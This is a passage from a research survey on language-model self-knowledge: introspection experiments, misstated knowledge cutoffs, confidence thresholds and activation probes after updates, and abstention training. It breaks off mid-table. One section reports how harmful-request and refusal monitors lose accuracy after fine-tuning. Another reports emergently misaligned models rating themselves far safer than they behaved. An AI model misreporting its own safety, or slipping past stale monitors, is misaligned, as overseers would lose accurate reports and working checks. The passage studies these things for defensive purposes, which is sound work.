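*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for computed reports by asking models what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might see the words "Near the summits of Mount" and have to give the second letter of its own continuation, without writing the continuation first. Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on datasets outside the training set rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

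Any model might learn this much from the examples, so they also trained other models on the same ones. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

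In a further experiment that resembles an update, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how the model answered, but the training data contained no questions about hypothetical behaviour, so nothing in it described the change. On new prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

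The predictions did follow the change, but only partly, since at least 43% of them matched neither the old behaviour nor the new.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally that it would continue with "Fuji" and then reporting the "u". The simulation would use the new weights, which would explain why the predictions followed the change. It would also explain why the method failed for properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story the model would write, because the model can't simulate a whole story in one step. Self-prediction didn't help with every short answer either. When the task was to predict whether Llama would abandon an answer after a challenge, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

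Simulation has a further limit when the question is whether the model knows a fact. By simulating its answer, a model could report the answer's second letter, which depends only on the answer, or how probable the answer is. It could not report whether the answer is true, because that also depends on the world.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself best merely because no other model resembles it as closely. They tested 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, they measured each model's preference in two ways:

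direct preference = ln P(sentence 1) − ln P(sentence 2)

prompted preference = ln P("1") − ln P("2"), when the prompt asks which sentence is better

If a model has special access to itself, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-copy, such as the same model trained from different random starting weights, but they did not. Similar models matched each other better than dissimilar ones, but after accounting for similarity, Song and colleagues found no closer match when both preferences came from the same model. Even within a single model, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result.

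The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues also found poor self-prediction before fine-tuning. They disagree about what Binder's models gained from fine-tuning. Song and colleagues point out that the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama did not control for similarity between models. Similarity does less to explain the result of the experiment with changed behaviour, because the old and new versions of GPT-4o were closely related and the predictions still fitted the new one better. Binder and colleagues argue that a different model given the same 1,000 answers would probably not change the same way, but a direct comparison would have been stronger evidence.

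Later papers mostly accept the results but dispute the word "introspection". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others because each has access to its own learned concepts, but that this does not require awareness of its own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that simulation gives a model access that outsiders lack, but they set a higher standard for introspection, requiring the model to represent its own internal states, not merely use them. Simulation would be enough for a developer who wants self-reports to stay accurate after an update.

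A report can also look computed when the model has inferred it from visible text. In one earlier experiment, a model correctly identified its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with guesses by models that saw only the prompt and the resulting sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the reports followed the style of the sentence instead of the setting. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request usually reported a high temperature, whatever the actual setting.

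### Reports that lag behind the model

A model's self-reports may take a long time to reflect an update, even when they eventually do. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, had to choose between washing machines. Each character had random preferences over five attributes, such as price and noise, but the training data showed only the choices. They then asked the model how much weight each character gave to each attribute.

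At checkpoint 1,000, the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but the model's reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became as accurate.

The late improvement came with a change in where the model stored the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the LoRA changes layer by layer, they found that the later checkpoint depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate than training all of them. They speculate that the model's existing mechanisms for describing things can use only information stored early enough. If the same is true of facts,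 which layers an update changes could affect whether a model can report what it has learned, though nobody has tested this. The delay isn't universal, since Gemma 4 31B learned to report accurately without one.

A model can also report more improvement than its behaviour shows. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers, which made the models broadly harmful, and then on the correct answers. After the second round, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the models' ratings of their own harmfulness, also from 0 to 1, fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The largest model had mostly recovered, but the two smaller ones rated themselves much safer than they were. The two scales aren't strictly comparable,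 because the harmfulness score counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Still, a developer relying on the smaller models' self-ratings would have thought the repair more complete than it was.

Most self-descriptions may contain little about the particular model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to predict their own behaviour on nine tests, such as how often they would drop a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35.

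Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the kinds of prediction they had practised, but the fine-tuning also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before fine-tuning. Any developer who trains a model on a description of itself faces this problem, because the description is based on the model before that training.

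### Why a model may misstate its cutoff

It is hard for a model to work out its own knowledge cutoff, because it would have to compare how much information it has about many different months, and no single question makes it do that. Recalling a date is easier, but the date may be wrong. A developer may have put it in the prompt or the fine-tuning data and not revised it after an update, or the model may have learned it from text about an older model.

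The developer's stated cutoff date isn't a perfect standard either. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that it may cover only the main training text, while user feedback collected later adds some newer information. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing more recent.

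*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured models' knowledge cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm found dates after which the scores dropped.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
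| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

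Claude Sonnet 4's stated cutoff was nine months earlier than its developer's date and eight months earlier than its last measured drop. Most of the other models' wrong dates were also too early, though Kimi K2's was later than its last measured drop.

September 2021 was the true cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and OpenChat 3.5 also gave that date, as did Gemini 2.0 Flash in one of its two answers. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-120b's training may have made it overly cautious about its knowledge. Another likely explanation is that these models were trained on text by or about early versions of ChatGPT and repeated ChatGPT's cutoff as their own.

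A drop in a model's score may not mark the end of a training phase. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's first drop, in February 2023, does. But 13 models from nine developers show a drop that month, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase together, so the questions or the available web text may have changed around then. Refusals also lower the scores, because the prompt told models not to speculate, so a drop can mean that a model became unwilling to answer even if it still had some knowledge.

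The paper compares one model before and after an update. Mistral Small 3.2 attempted only 15 questions about events in 2025 and got them all wrong. A version that other developers had trained on more text scored at least one point on 47 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues attribute the full scores to guesses or marking errors. The further training seems to have made the model more likely to answer questions beyond its knowledge, much like the fine-tuned models that stopped abstaining. That training also included new chat training, so the added text may not be the cause.

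The cutoff date a model recalls can affect its other answers. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, one month after the official date, it correctly answered 15 November in San Francisco. They can't rule out that the model guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. If it wasn't guessing, a wrong cutoff date in the prompt or training data could make a model deny facts that an update had added.

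### Denying known facts and claiming unknown ones

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models know with what they claim to know, one fact at a time. They used 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. The models first chose the right value from three or four options. A separate question listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess.

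The researchers measured knowledge without the 886 numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would score about 27% on the rest. The two right-hand columns divide the facts by whether the model claimed to know them.

| Model | Right answers | Facts it claimed to know | Right among facts it denied knowing | Wrong among facts it claimed to know |
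|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 42% |

GPT-5 rarely claimed to know a fact that it got wrong, but it denied knowing many facts that it got right when asked. Llama had the opposite problem and claimed to know many facts that it got wrong. All four models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know, even among facts from the same period, so these claims are somewhat informative.

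Some of the denials may be reasonable, because a vague memory could be enough to recognise the right price in a list but not to state it. For example, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 but picked the correct $55.51 from four options. The gap between choosing correctly and claiming to know was largest for share prices, at 59% against 5% for GPT-5, and small for interest-rate decisions. The test therefore shows that a denial doesn't rule out useful knowledge, but not that every denial was false.

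The wording of the question changed the claims more than the answers:

| Model | Claimed to know, asked to recall | Claimed to know, asked to predict | Claimed to know, asked to predict as of the previous month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 39% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 33% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 0% |

The third version told the model to assume it was the last day of the month before the event. This changed accuracy by no more than one point, but three of the models nearly stopped claiming to know the outcome. They may just have been following the instruction, since nobody could have known the outcome on that date. This is a serious problem for anyone testing a model's forecasts on past events, because the model can present a remembered figure as a prediction.

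Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's knowledge and its claims to knowledge ended. For GPT-5, both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama's accuracy fell towards chance for facts after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts up to early 2023 and gave its cutoff as December 2023. On the news questions from Pęzik and colleagues, the same Llama model's knowledge extended to September 2023. A single cutoff date can't describe both results, so a model could give its official date correctly and still mislead users about what it knows.

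### Knowing about a change without using it

A model may also have learned about a change and still give the old answer. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province certain communes and wards belong to, using their old addresses. Many were in provinces that no longer exist, such as Bình Dương, now part of Ho Chi Minh City. It asked each question plainly, then with an "as of" date after the reform, then with a mention of the 2025 reorganisation.

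Comparing answers to these versions shows whether a model lacks knowledge of the reform or has it but defaults to the old province. A model without that knowledge gives the old province every time, as did nearly all the open models of up to 35 billion parameters that the researchers ran themselves. A model with it can give the new province once the question points to the right period. However, mentioning the reform can also prompt a guess. MiniMax-M3 never gave the new province when asked plainly, but did so 43% of the time when the question mentioned a reorganisation and at most 8% of the time when only a date was added. Adding only a date is therefore the safer test.

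At least 20 models knew about the reform, meaning they gave the new province for at least half of the affected places when the question mentioned the reform. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases. Adding only a date to the question raised this share to 100% for six of the 20, but Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20%, compared with 78% when the question named the reform.

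Newer versions did not always do better. GPT-5.5 gave only the old province when asked plainly, even though the service running it had supplied the current date. Of 13 Claude versions, the four oldest lacked knowledge of the reform. The nine newer ones had it, but when asked plainly, only Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave the new province alone about half the time, and the other seven did so at most 10% of the time. Some answers gave both provinces. Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the old one first and then mentioned the change, which at least warns the user.

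An old address might itself suggest that the user wants the old province. To check this, Phan and Nguyen used ward names that are still valid and left out the abolished districts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in at least 85% of cases, so their old answers seem to depend on how the user frames the question. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, even though its knowledge included the reform.

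Putting today's date in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, did not reliably fix the problem. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases. Putting the date in the question worked better, and with reasoning switched on it eliminated these answers in seven of eight models. But it also made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 start assigning places in unchanged provinces to neighbouring ones.

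A model's default answer could mislead a developer checking an update. The model would give the old answer to a plain question, which would suggest that it had not learned the new fact. It would give the new answer to a question that named the change, which would suggest that users were already getting that answer. Phan and Nguyen leave open whether fine-tuning or editing can change a model's default answer as well as its knowledge.

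## Confidence thresholds after repeated updates

A system that acts on a model's confidence can have several cut-offs. A customer-service system might show the model's answer when confidence is above 0.8, search the company's documents when it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and pass the question to a person when it is below 0.5. Developers choose these cut-offs by testing one version of the model on questions with known answers, and may then keep them through many later versions.

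Stating the confidence cut-off in the prompt is a poor substitute for applying it outside the model. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether open models follow such an instruction. In eight models, raising the required confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than five percentage points. At a required confidence of 0.75, applying the cut-off outside the model scored better in seven of the eight.

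A fitted cut-off is reliable as long as nothing else changes. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used half of the test questions to find the cut-off that would produce a chosen abstention rate. On the other half, the actual rate differed from the chosen one by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. But changing the prompt can make a cut-off unreliable. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a cut-off meant to limit the error rate to 10%. It still worked when the prompt was worded more formally, but the error rate rose to 20.3% when the prompt asked for reasoning. Refitting the cut-off lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

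### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. It produces a set of candidate answers for each question, and the developer decides how often the set should contain the right one. This share is the coverage. For a coverage of 90%, the steps are:

1. Set aside some labelled questions, say 200, and never train the model on them.
2. Score the right answer to each question as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives it. An unexpected right answer gets a high score.
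3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (200 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. This is the 181st score, and it becomes the threshold.
4. For each new question, keep every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If a new question comes from the same source as the 200, and the same model scores all of them, the score of its right answer is equally likely to land in any of 201 positions. It therefore has a 181 ÷ 201 chance, or just over 90%, of landing in the first 181. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, or even good at the task, because a weaker model gets larger sets. A system can then answer when the set contains one candidate and ask a person when it contains several.

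An update breaks the argument, because the old scores came from one model and the new ones come from another.

### A right answer that drops out

Suppose the threshold is 2.3. Since −ln(0.10) is 2.3, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.10. The table shows one question before and after a hypothetical update.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A (wrong) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
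| Answer B (right) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Answer C (wrong) | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Answer D (wrong) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Set of candidates | A and B | A |

The model ranks A first both times, so its accuracy hasn't changed. But the right answer's score has risen from 1.9 to 3.0, which is above the threshold. Before the update, the system would have passed this question to a person because two answers were still possible, but now it gives the wrong answer without a warning.

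### Coverage and accuracy over a sequence of tasks

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured how much coverage models lose in this way. They used LoRA to fine-tune five open models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on eight sequences of tasks. One sequence contained six language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Others moved from general questions to legal or medical ones, or through five news topics. After each task, the researchers retested the model with the old thresholds, which they had fitted for 90% coverage.

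The models lost an average of 20.6 points of coverage and 5.4 points of accuracy, excluding a code-writing sequence, where conformal prediction fits less well. Shihab and colleagues report that coverage fell about 3.4 times as much as accuracy, although those two averages imply a ratio of 3.8. In the worst case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

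Ten standard methods for preventing forgetting protected accuracy much better than coverage. Ordinary fine-tuning on a sequence of several kinds of task lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy by 8.3 points and its coverage by 33.1 points. Mixing in 5% of the earlier training examples reduced these losses to 1.7 and 22.8 points, and no other method did better on coverage. These methods are mainly designed to keep the model's top answer right, which doesn't stop a second-placed answer from losing probability. Replaying old examples may add to the problem, since Wang and colleagues found that training on questions a model can already answer inflates its confidence.

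The researchers report one run task by task, and its results make the size of the effect less certain. After training on film reviews, Pythia-1.4B's coverage on MNLI, a three-option task about whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.87 to 0.34. Its accuracy moved by only two points, but it started at 30%, slightly worse than guessing. With accuracy that low, the model could reach 87% coverage only by including more than one option in most of its prediction sets. Coverage of 0.34 is about what single-option sets would give. The update seems to have made the model confident on a task it could not do before or after. That is a real failure, but it is weak evidence about tasks the model had mastered. The model also started at or below the level of guessing on two more of the six tasks.

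Coverage in this run later recovered, averaging 0.93 over the six tasks at the end of the sequence. This was slightly above its starting level because the sets had become too large on some tasks. However, the summary table shows a 15-point loss at the same point for the same model, averaged over three runs. Either the runs differ greatly or the two tables report different quantities.

Shihab and colleagues explain the losses by changes in the whole distribution of scores, which accuracy doesn't capture. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions before and after training, and this gap explained 89% of the variation in coverage changes. The change in accuracy explained only 18%. The first figure is partly built in, however. Coverage is the share of right answers that score below the threshold, which is one point on the same curve, so

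|change in coverage| ≤ largest value of |F_before(t) − F_after(t)|

where F(t) is the share of right answers with a score of at most t.

### Refitting the threshold

The same paper compares several repairs for Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence.

| Repair | Points of coverage lost |
|---|---|
| None, old threshold kept | 33.1 |
| One threshold, refitted on the latest task | 12.8 |
| Temperature adjusted for each task | 11.4 |
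| One threshold, refitted on all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| A threshold for each task, refitted on 200 held-out examples | 1.8 |
| A threshold for each task, refitted on 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

The researchers' own method is to refit on 200 held-out examples per task. The developer keeps these examples out of training permanently, runs them through every new version of the model, and repeats the conformal steps. The remaining loss was 4.8 points with 50 examples per task, 1.8 with 200, and 0.6 with 1,000. The 1.8 points may be mostly chance, because the 90% guarantee is an average over all the samples a developer might have drawn, and the coverage from a single sample of 200 typically varies by about two points.

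In one table, this method also reduces the accuracy loss to 1.9 points. Refitting can't have caused that reduction, because a new threshold doesn't change the model's answers. In another table, the accuracy loss is eight points, which fits the figure for ordinary fine-tuning.

Pooling does worse because it guarantees 90% coverage only for the mixture of tasks. Suppose a developer pools 100 questions from an easy task and 100 from a hard one. A threshold that keeps 99 right answers on the easy task and 81 on the hard task has 90% coverage overall, but only 81% for someone who asks only hard questions. The more a task differs from the mixture, the larger its shortfall can be. The number of options also matters. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) suggests this as a reason why a single cut-off on the highest probability did badly across tasks. With two options, the top answer always has a probability of at least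 0.5, but with ten, a probability of 0.15 can be enough to rank first.

The same reasoning suggests that edited and untouched facts need separate thresholds, since Hasegawa and colleagues found that successful edits leave a model underconfident about the edited facts. Shihab and colleagues didn't test anything like this. Their tasks were mostly classification, and the training was meant to teach each task rather than replace particular facts. After a factual update, the developer also has to correct the labels of any held-out examples it affects. If an update tells a model that a company has moved from Leeds to Oslo, a held-out question that still has "Leeds" as the right answer will distort the new threshold.

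### When refitting is enough

Refitting the threshold restores coverage even if confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that guesses among four options can have 90% coverage if its prediction sets contain nearly all of them, but such sets are useless for deciding what to answer. Shihab and colleagues conclude that their models had a stale threshold rather than a lasting loss of ability, but they don't report how large the sets were after refitting, so this conclusion goes further than their evidence.

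*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gives clearer evidence that a model's confidence can rise while still separating right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. It compared models before and after training on human preferences. Across four training recipes, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9.3 points, while accuracy barely changed. After a temperature adjustment, AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, stayed within 0.016 of its earlier value. A developer could handle this by refitting the threshold, but that would not have been enough after Anand's thousand edits, which damaged the ranking itself.

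A threshold can also go stale without any change to the weights. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example above, this would cut the right answer's probability from 0.15 to about 0.04 and push it out of the set, without changing the order of the answers.

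The tests covered eight small models at a temperature of 0.5 and the lowest precision. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, thresholds fitted under these same settings gave 90.2% coverage. Thresholds fitted under other settings gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst, and thresholds fitted to examples pooled from all 12 settings gave only 68.6%. On a test of mobile-phone commands, coverage fell by only a few points on average. Fitting a threshold for every setting and using the most lenient one restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the prediction sets larger.

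Even a successful refit can change individual decisions. *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) found this in image classifiers whose list of possible labels grows over time. Recalibrating kept coverage at its target, but the system still treated some images differently than before. A user who gets an answer one week may therefore get a refusal the next, even though coverage is the same.

### Probes fitted to an earlier version

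Probes can also become inaccurate after an update, because developers train them on a particular model's activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models and used them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests a model should refuse, but none measured a model's knowledge.

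Fine-tuning with LoRA, or with a variant that starts from a quantized model, lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. Quantization alone did so in only 1% to 3%. Across all updates, AUROC fell this much in 57% of cases for personal-data probes and 8% for refusal probes, even though some updates retrained the models' refusals.

The updated models had kept most of the information. When Duan trained new probes on them, the probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the original probes without labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probes to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 stale cases tested, though the standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its loss or reached an AUROC of 0.70.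 But the personal-data probes, which had suffered most, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

After a model is updated, a probe can still rank requests well while its old threshold wrongly flags more of them. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to later models built from the same bases. Some of these were chat models, and others were reasoning models, fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model. On the main test, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models at the same threshold.

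Other fine-tuning can damage the ranking as well. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) used the same main set of prompts as Tsatsos and fine-tuned two Qwen models on just 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Ordinary probes lost about 5 to 10 points of AUROC. The researchers also trained probes on each prompt's distance from a fixed set of reference prompts, using activations from several layers at once. These probes lost 0.1 to 4.2 points. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will still work afterward.

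Evidence about probes for knowledge is less direct. The closest is *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), whose probes predict whether a model will succeed at a task. One type, trained on an early checkpoint of an Olmo3 model, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final version. The AUROC of another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The stable type may have learned mainly which questions are hard, and that would change little during training. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) appeared to have the same limitation.

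Mapping activations between models can also preserve a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved such a signal between base models and instruction-tuned ones, with a map fitted on unlabelled examples of the task. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the transferred signal achieved at least 93% of the accuracy gain from a signal fitted directly to the receiving model. On ARC, a set of science questions, it achieved 61% to 92%. In the main tests, which moved the signal between different instruction-tuned models, a map fitted only on ordinary questions recovered just 16% of the gain on ARC. A developer who realigns a probe this way should fit the map on prompts similar to those the probe will be used on.

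A probe is unlikely to work on an unrelated model without a map between the two. In a small test in *CHORD* (2026), the performance of three trained detectors of made-up answers fell close to chance when the researchers moved them to other models.

Refitting a knowledge probe takes few labelled examples, at least for familiar kinds of question. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that 128 to 256 were enough for a useful probe, about as many as Shihab and colleagues needed for a threshold. The same probes did clearly worse on other datasets, so the examples have to resemble the questions users ask. A new probe may also be weaker than the one it replaces. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), after LoRA-style fine-tuning, the best probe for detecting made-up answers improved on TriviaQA, got worse on NQ-Open, and varied between models on a third dataset. The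 probes were freshly fitted, so a stale fit can't explain the decline on NQ-Open.

Another option is to keep the same detector and run it on the text that each new model writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), detectors built on one model were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 worse in AUROC when they checked text from another. But such a detector relies on the knowledge of the model it was built on, so after a factual update it might flag the new, correct answer as a hallucination.

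### Successive releases

A new release usually combines many changes, and it can fail questions the old version got right, even if it is better overall. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models such as Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. When asked to name the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as right, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On the coding test HumanEval, the older models solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each newer model failed between 10 and 17 of the ones its predecessor had solved.

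The new model's confidence was the best predictor of lost answers on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the two versions' probabilities more often added useful information. The old model's low confidence explained only part of the losses, so a developer can't find them all by checking the questions where its confidence was low. Sheng and Lu measured accuracy but not abstention rates or calibration, so their results don't show whether a threshold fitted to Qwen2.5 would suit Qwen3.

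They also sketch a system that sends risky questions back to the old model. This could work for lost skills, but it is doubtful for facts that have changed. An answer about the company that moved to Oslo could look risky because the update changed it, and the old model would then give the outdated answer, "Leeds".

Such comparisons need access to a model's internal outputs, which companies that only host their models usually don't provide. Customers can't look up the change in calibration either, because the public reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked had no calibration results. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) warns that the weights of some hosted models, or the way they run, may change without a visible new version number. A customer's threshold could then become outdated without the customer knowing that the model had changed.

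*ConformalGuard* (2026) gives a safe order of steps for any update: freezing the new model, collecting fresh labelled examples, scoring them, recomputing the thresholds, and only then deploying. Customers of a hosted model can't freeze it, but they can run the same held-out questions through it at regular intervals and refit their thresholds when the scores change.

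## Training abstention to follow changing knowledge

Refitting a threshold changes how a system uses a model's confidence, but not the model's replies. To teach a model when to say "I don't know", developers usually fine-tune it on examples that match what it knows. But fine-tuning also changes what the model knows, so an example can become wrong during training.

### Labels from before the training

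Zhang, Diao and colleagues set out the basic method in *R-Tuning* (2023). They had a model answer each training question once, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. Later researchers often use a variant in which "I don't know" replaces the answer to every question the model got wrong.

The method usually made a model's confidence a better guide to which of its answers were right. This was measured by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU subjects that had appeared in training, the largest model, LLaMA-13B, scored 68.9%, against 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes did better, as with LLaMA-7B on unfamiliar topics in another dataset (78.1% against 74.6%).

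The labels describe the model before training, so they can become outdated as it learns. Suppose a developer samples ten answers to "What is the capital of Toledo District?" and only three give the right one, Punta Gorda. If the cut-off is half, the question is labelled "I don't know". Midway through training, practice on other geography questions has improved the model's recall, and it now gives "Punta Gorda" a probability of 0.7 and "I don't know" 0.2. The loss on the old label is −ln(0.2), or 1.61, while the loss on "Punta Gorda" would be 0.36. Training therefore pushes the model away from a right answer and may also teach it to decline other questions it could answer.

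Keeping the answers in the training data doesn't avoid the problem, because the model is then trained on both "Punta Gorda" and "I am unsure", and "I am unsure" becomes false once the model has learned the answer.

### Leaving out labels that may expire

Zhu, Ma and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024). They report that labelling by correctness alone cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%, because the model declined questions it could have answered. Their method, CRaFT, starts with a trial run in which they fine-tune the model on questions it already answers correctly and confidently, to avoid adding new facts, and then measure its knowledge again.

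Before the trial, Llama3-8B-Instruct gave the right option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 MMLU questions. After the trial, that probability had risen on 3,571 of them, or 69%. Labels do go out of date, but the 69% greatly overstates how many, since even a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 would count and a change with no particular direction might raise about half. Of the nearly 9,000 questions that started at 0.5 or above, only 1,169 rose, so the trial may partly have made the probabilities less extreme. On TriviaQA, which was scored by the share of ten sampled answers that were right, only 12% to 22.5% of the low-scoring questions improved.

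Among questions that started below the cut-off, CRaFT keeps those that got worse in the trial, with the label "I don't know", and drops the rest. A second filter deals with near-identical questions that have opposite labels by keeping the known questions on which the model was most certain and the unknown ones on which it was least certain. The researchers then train the original model on the remaining questions.

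They score the result as

score = right − wrong × (original right ÷ original wrong)

A model that declined questions at random would lose right and wrong answers in proportion and score zero. These are the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct on MMLU:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
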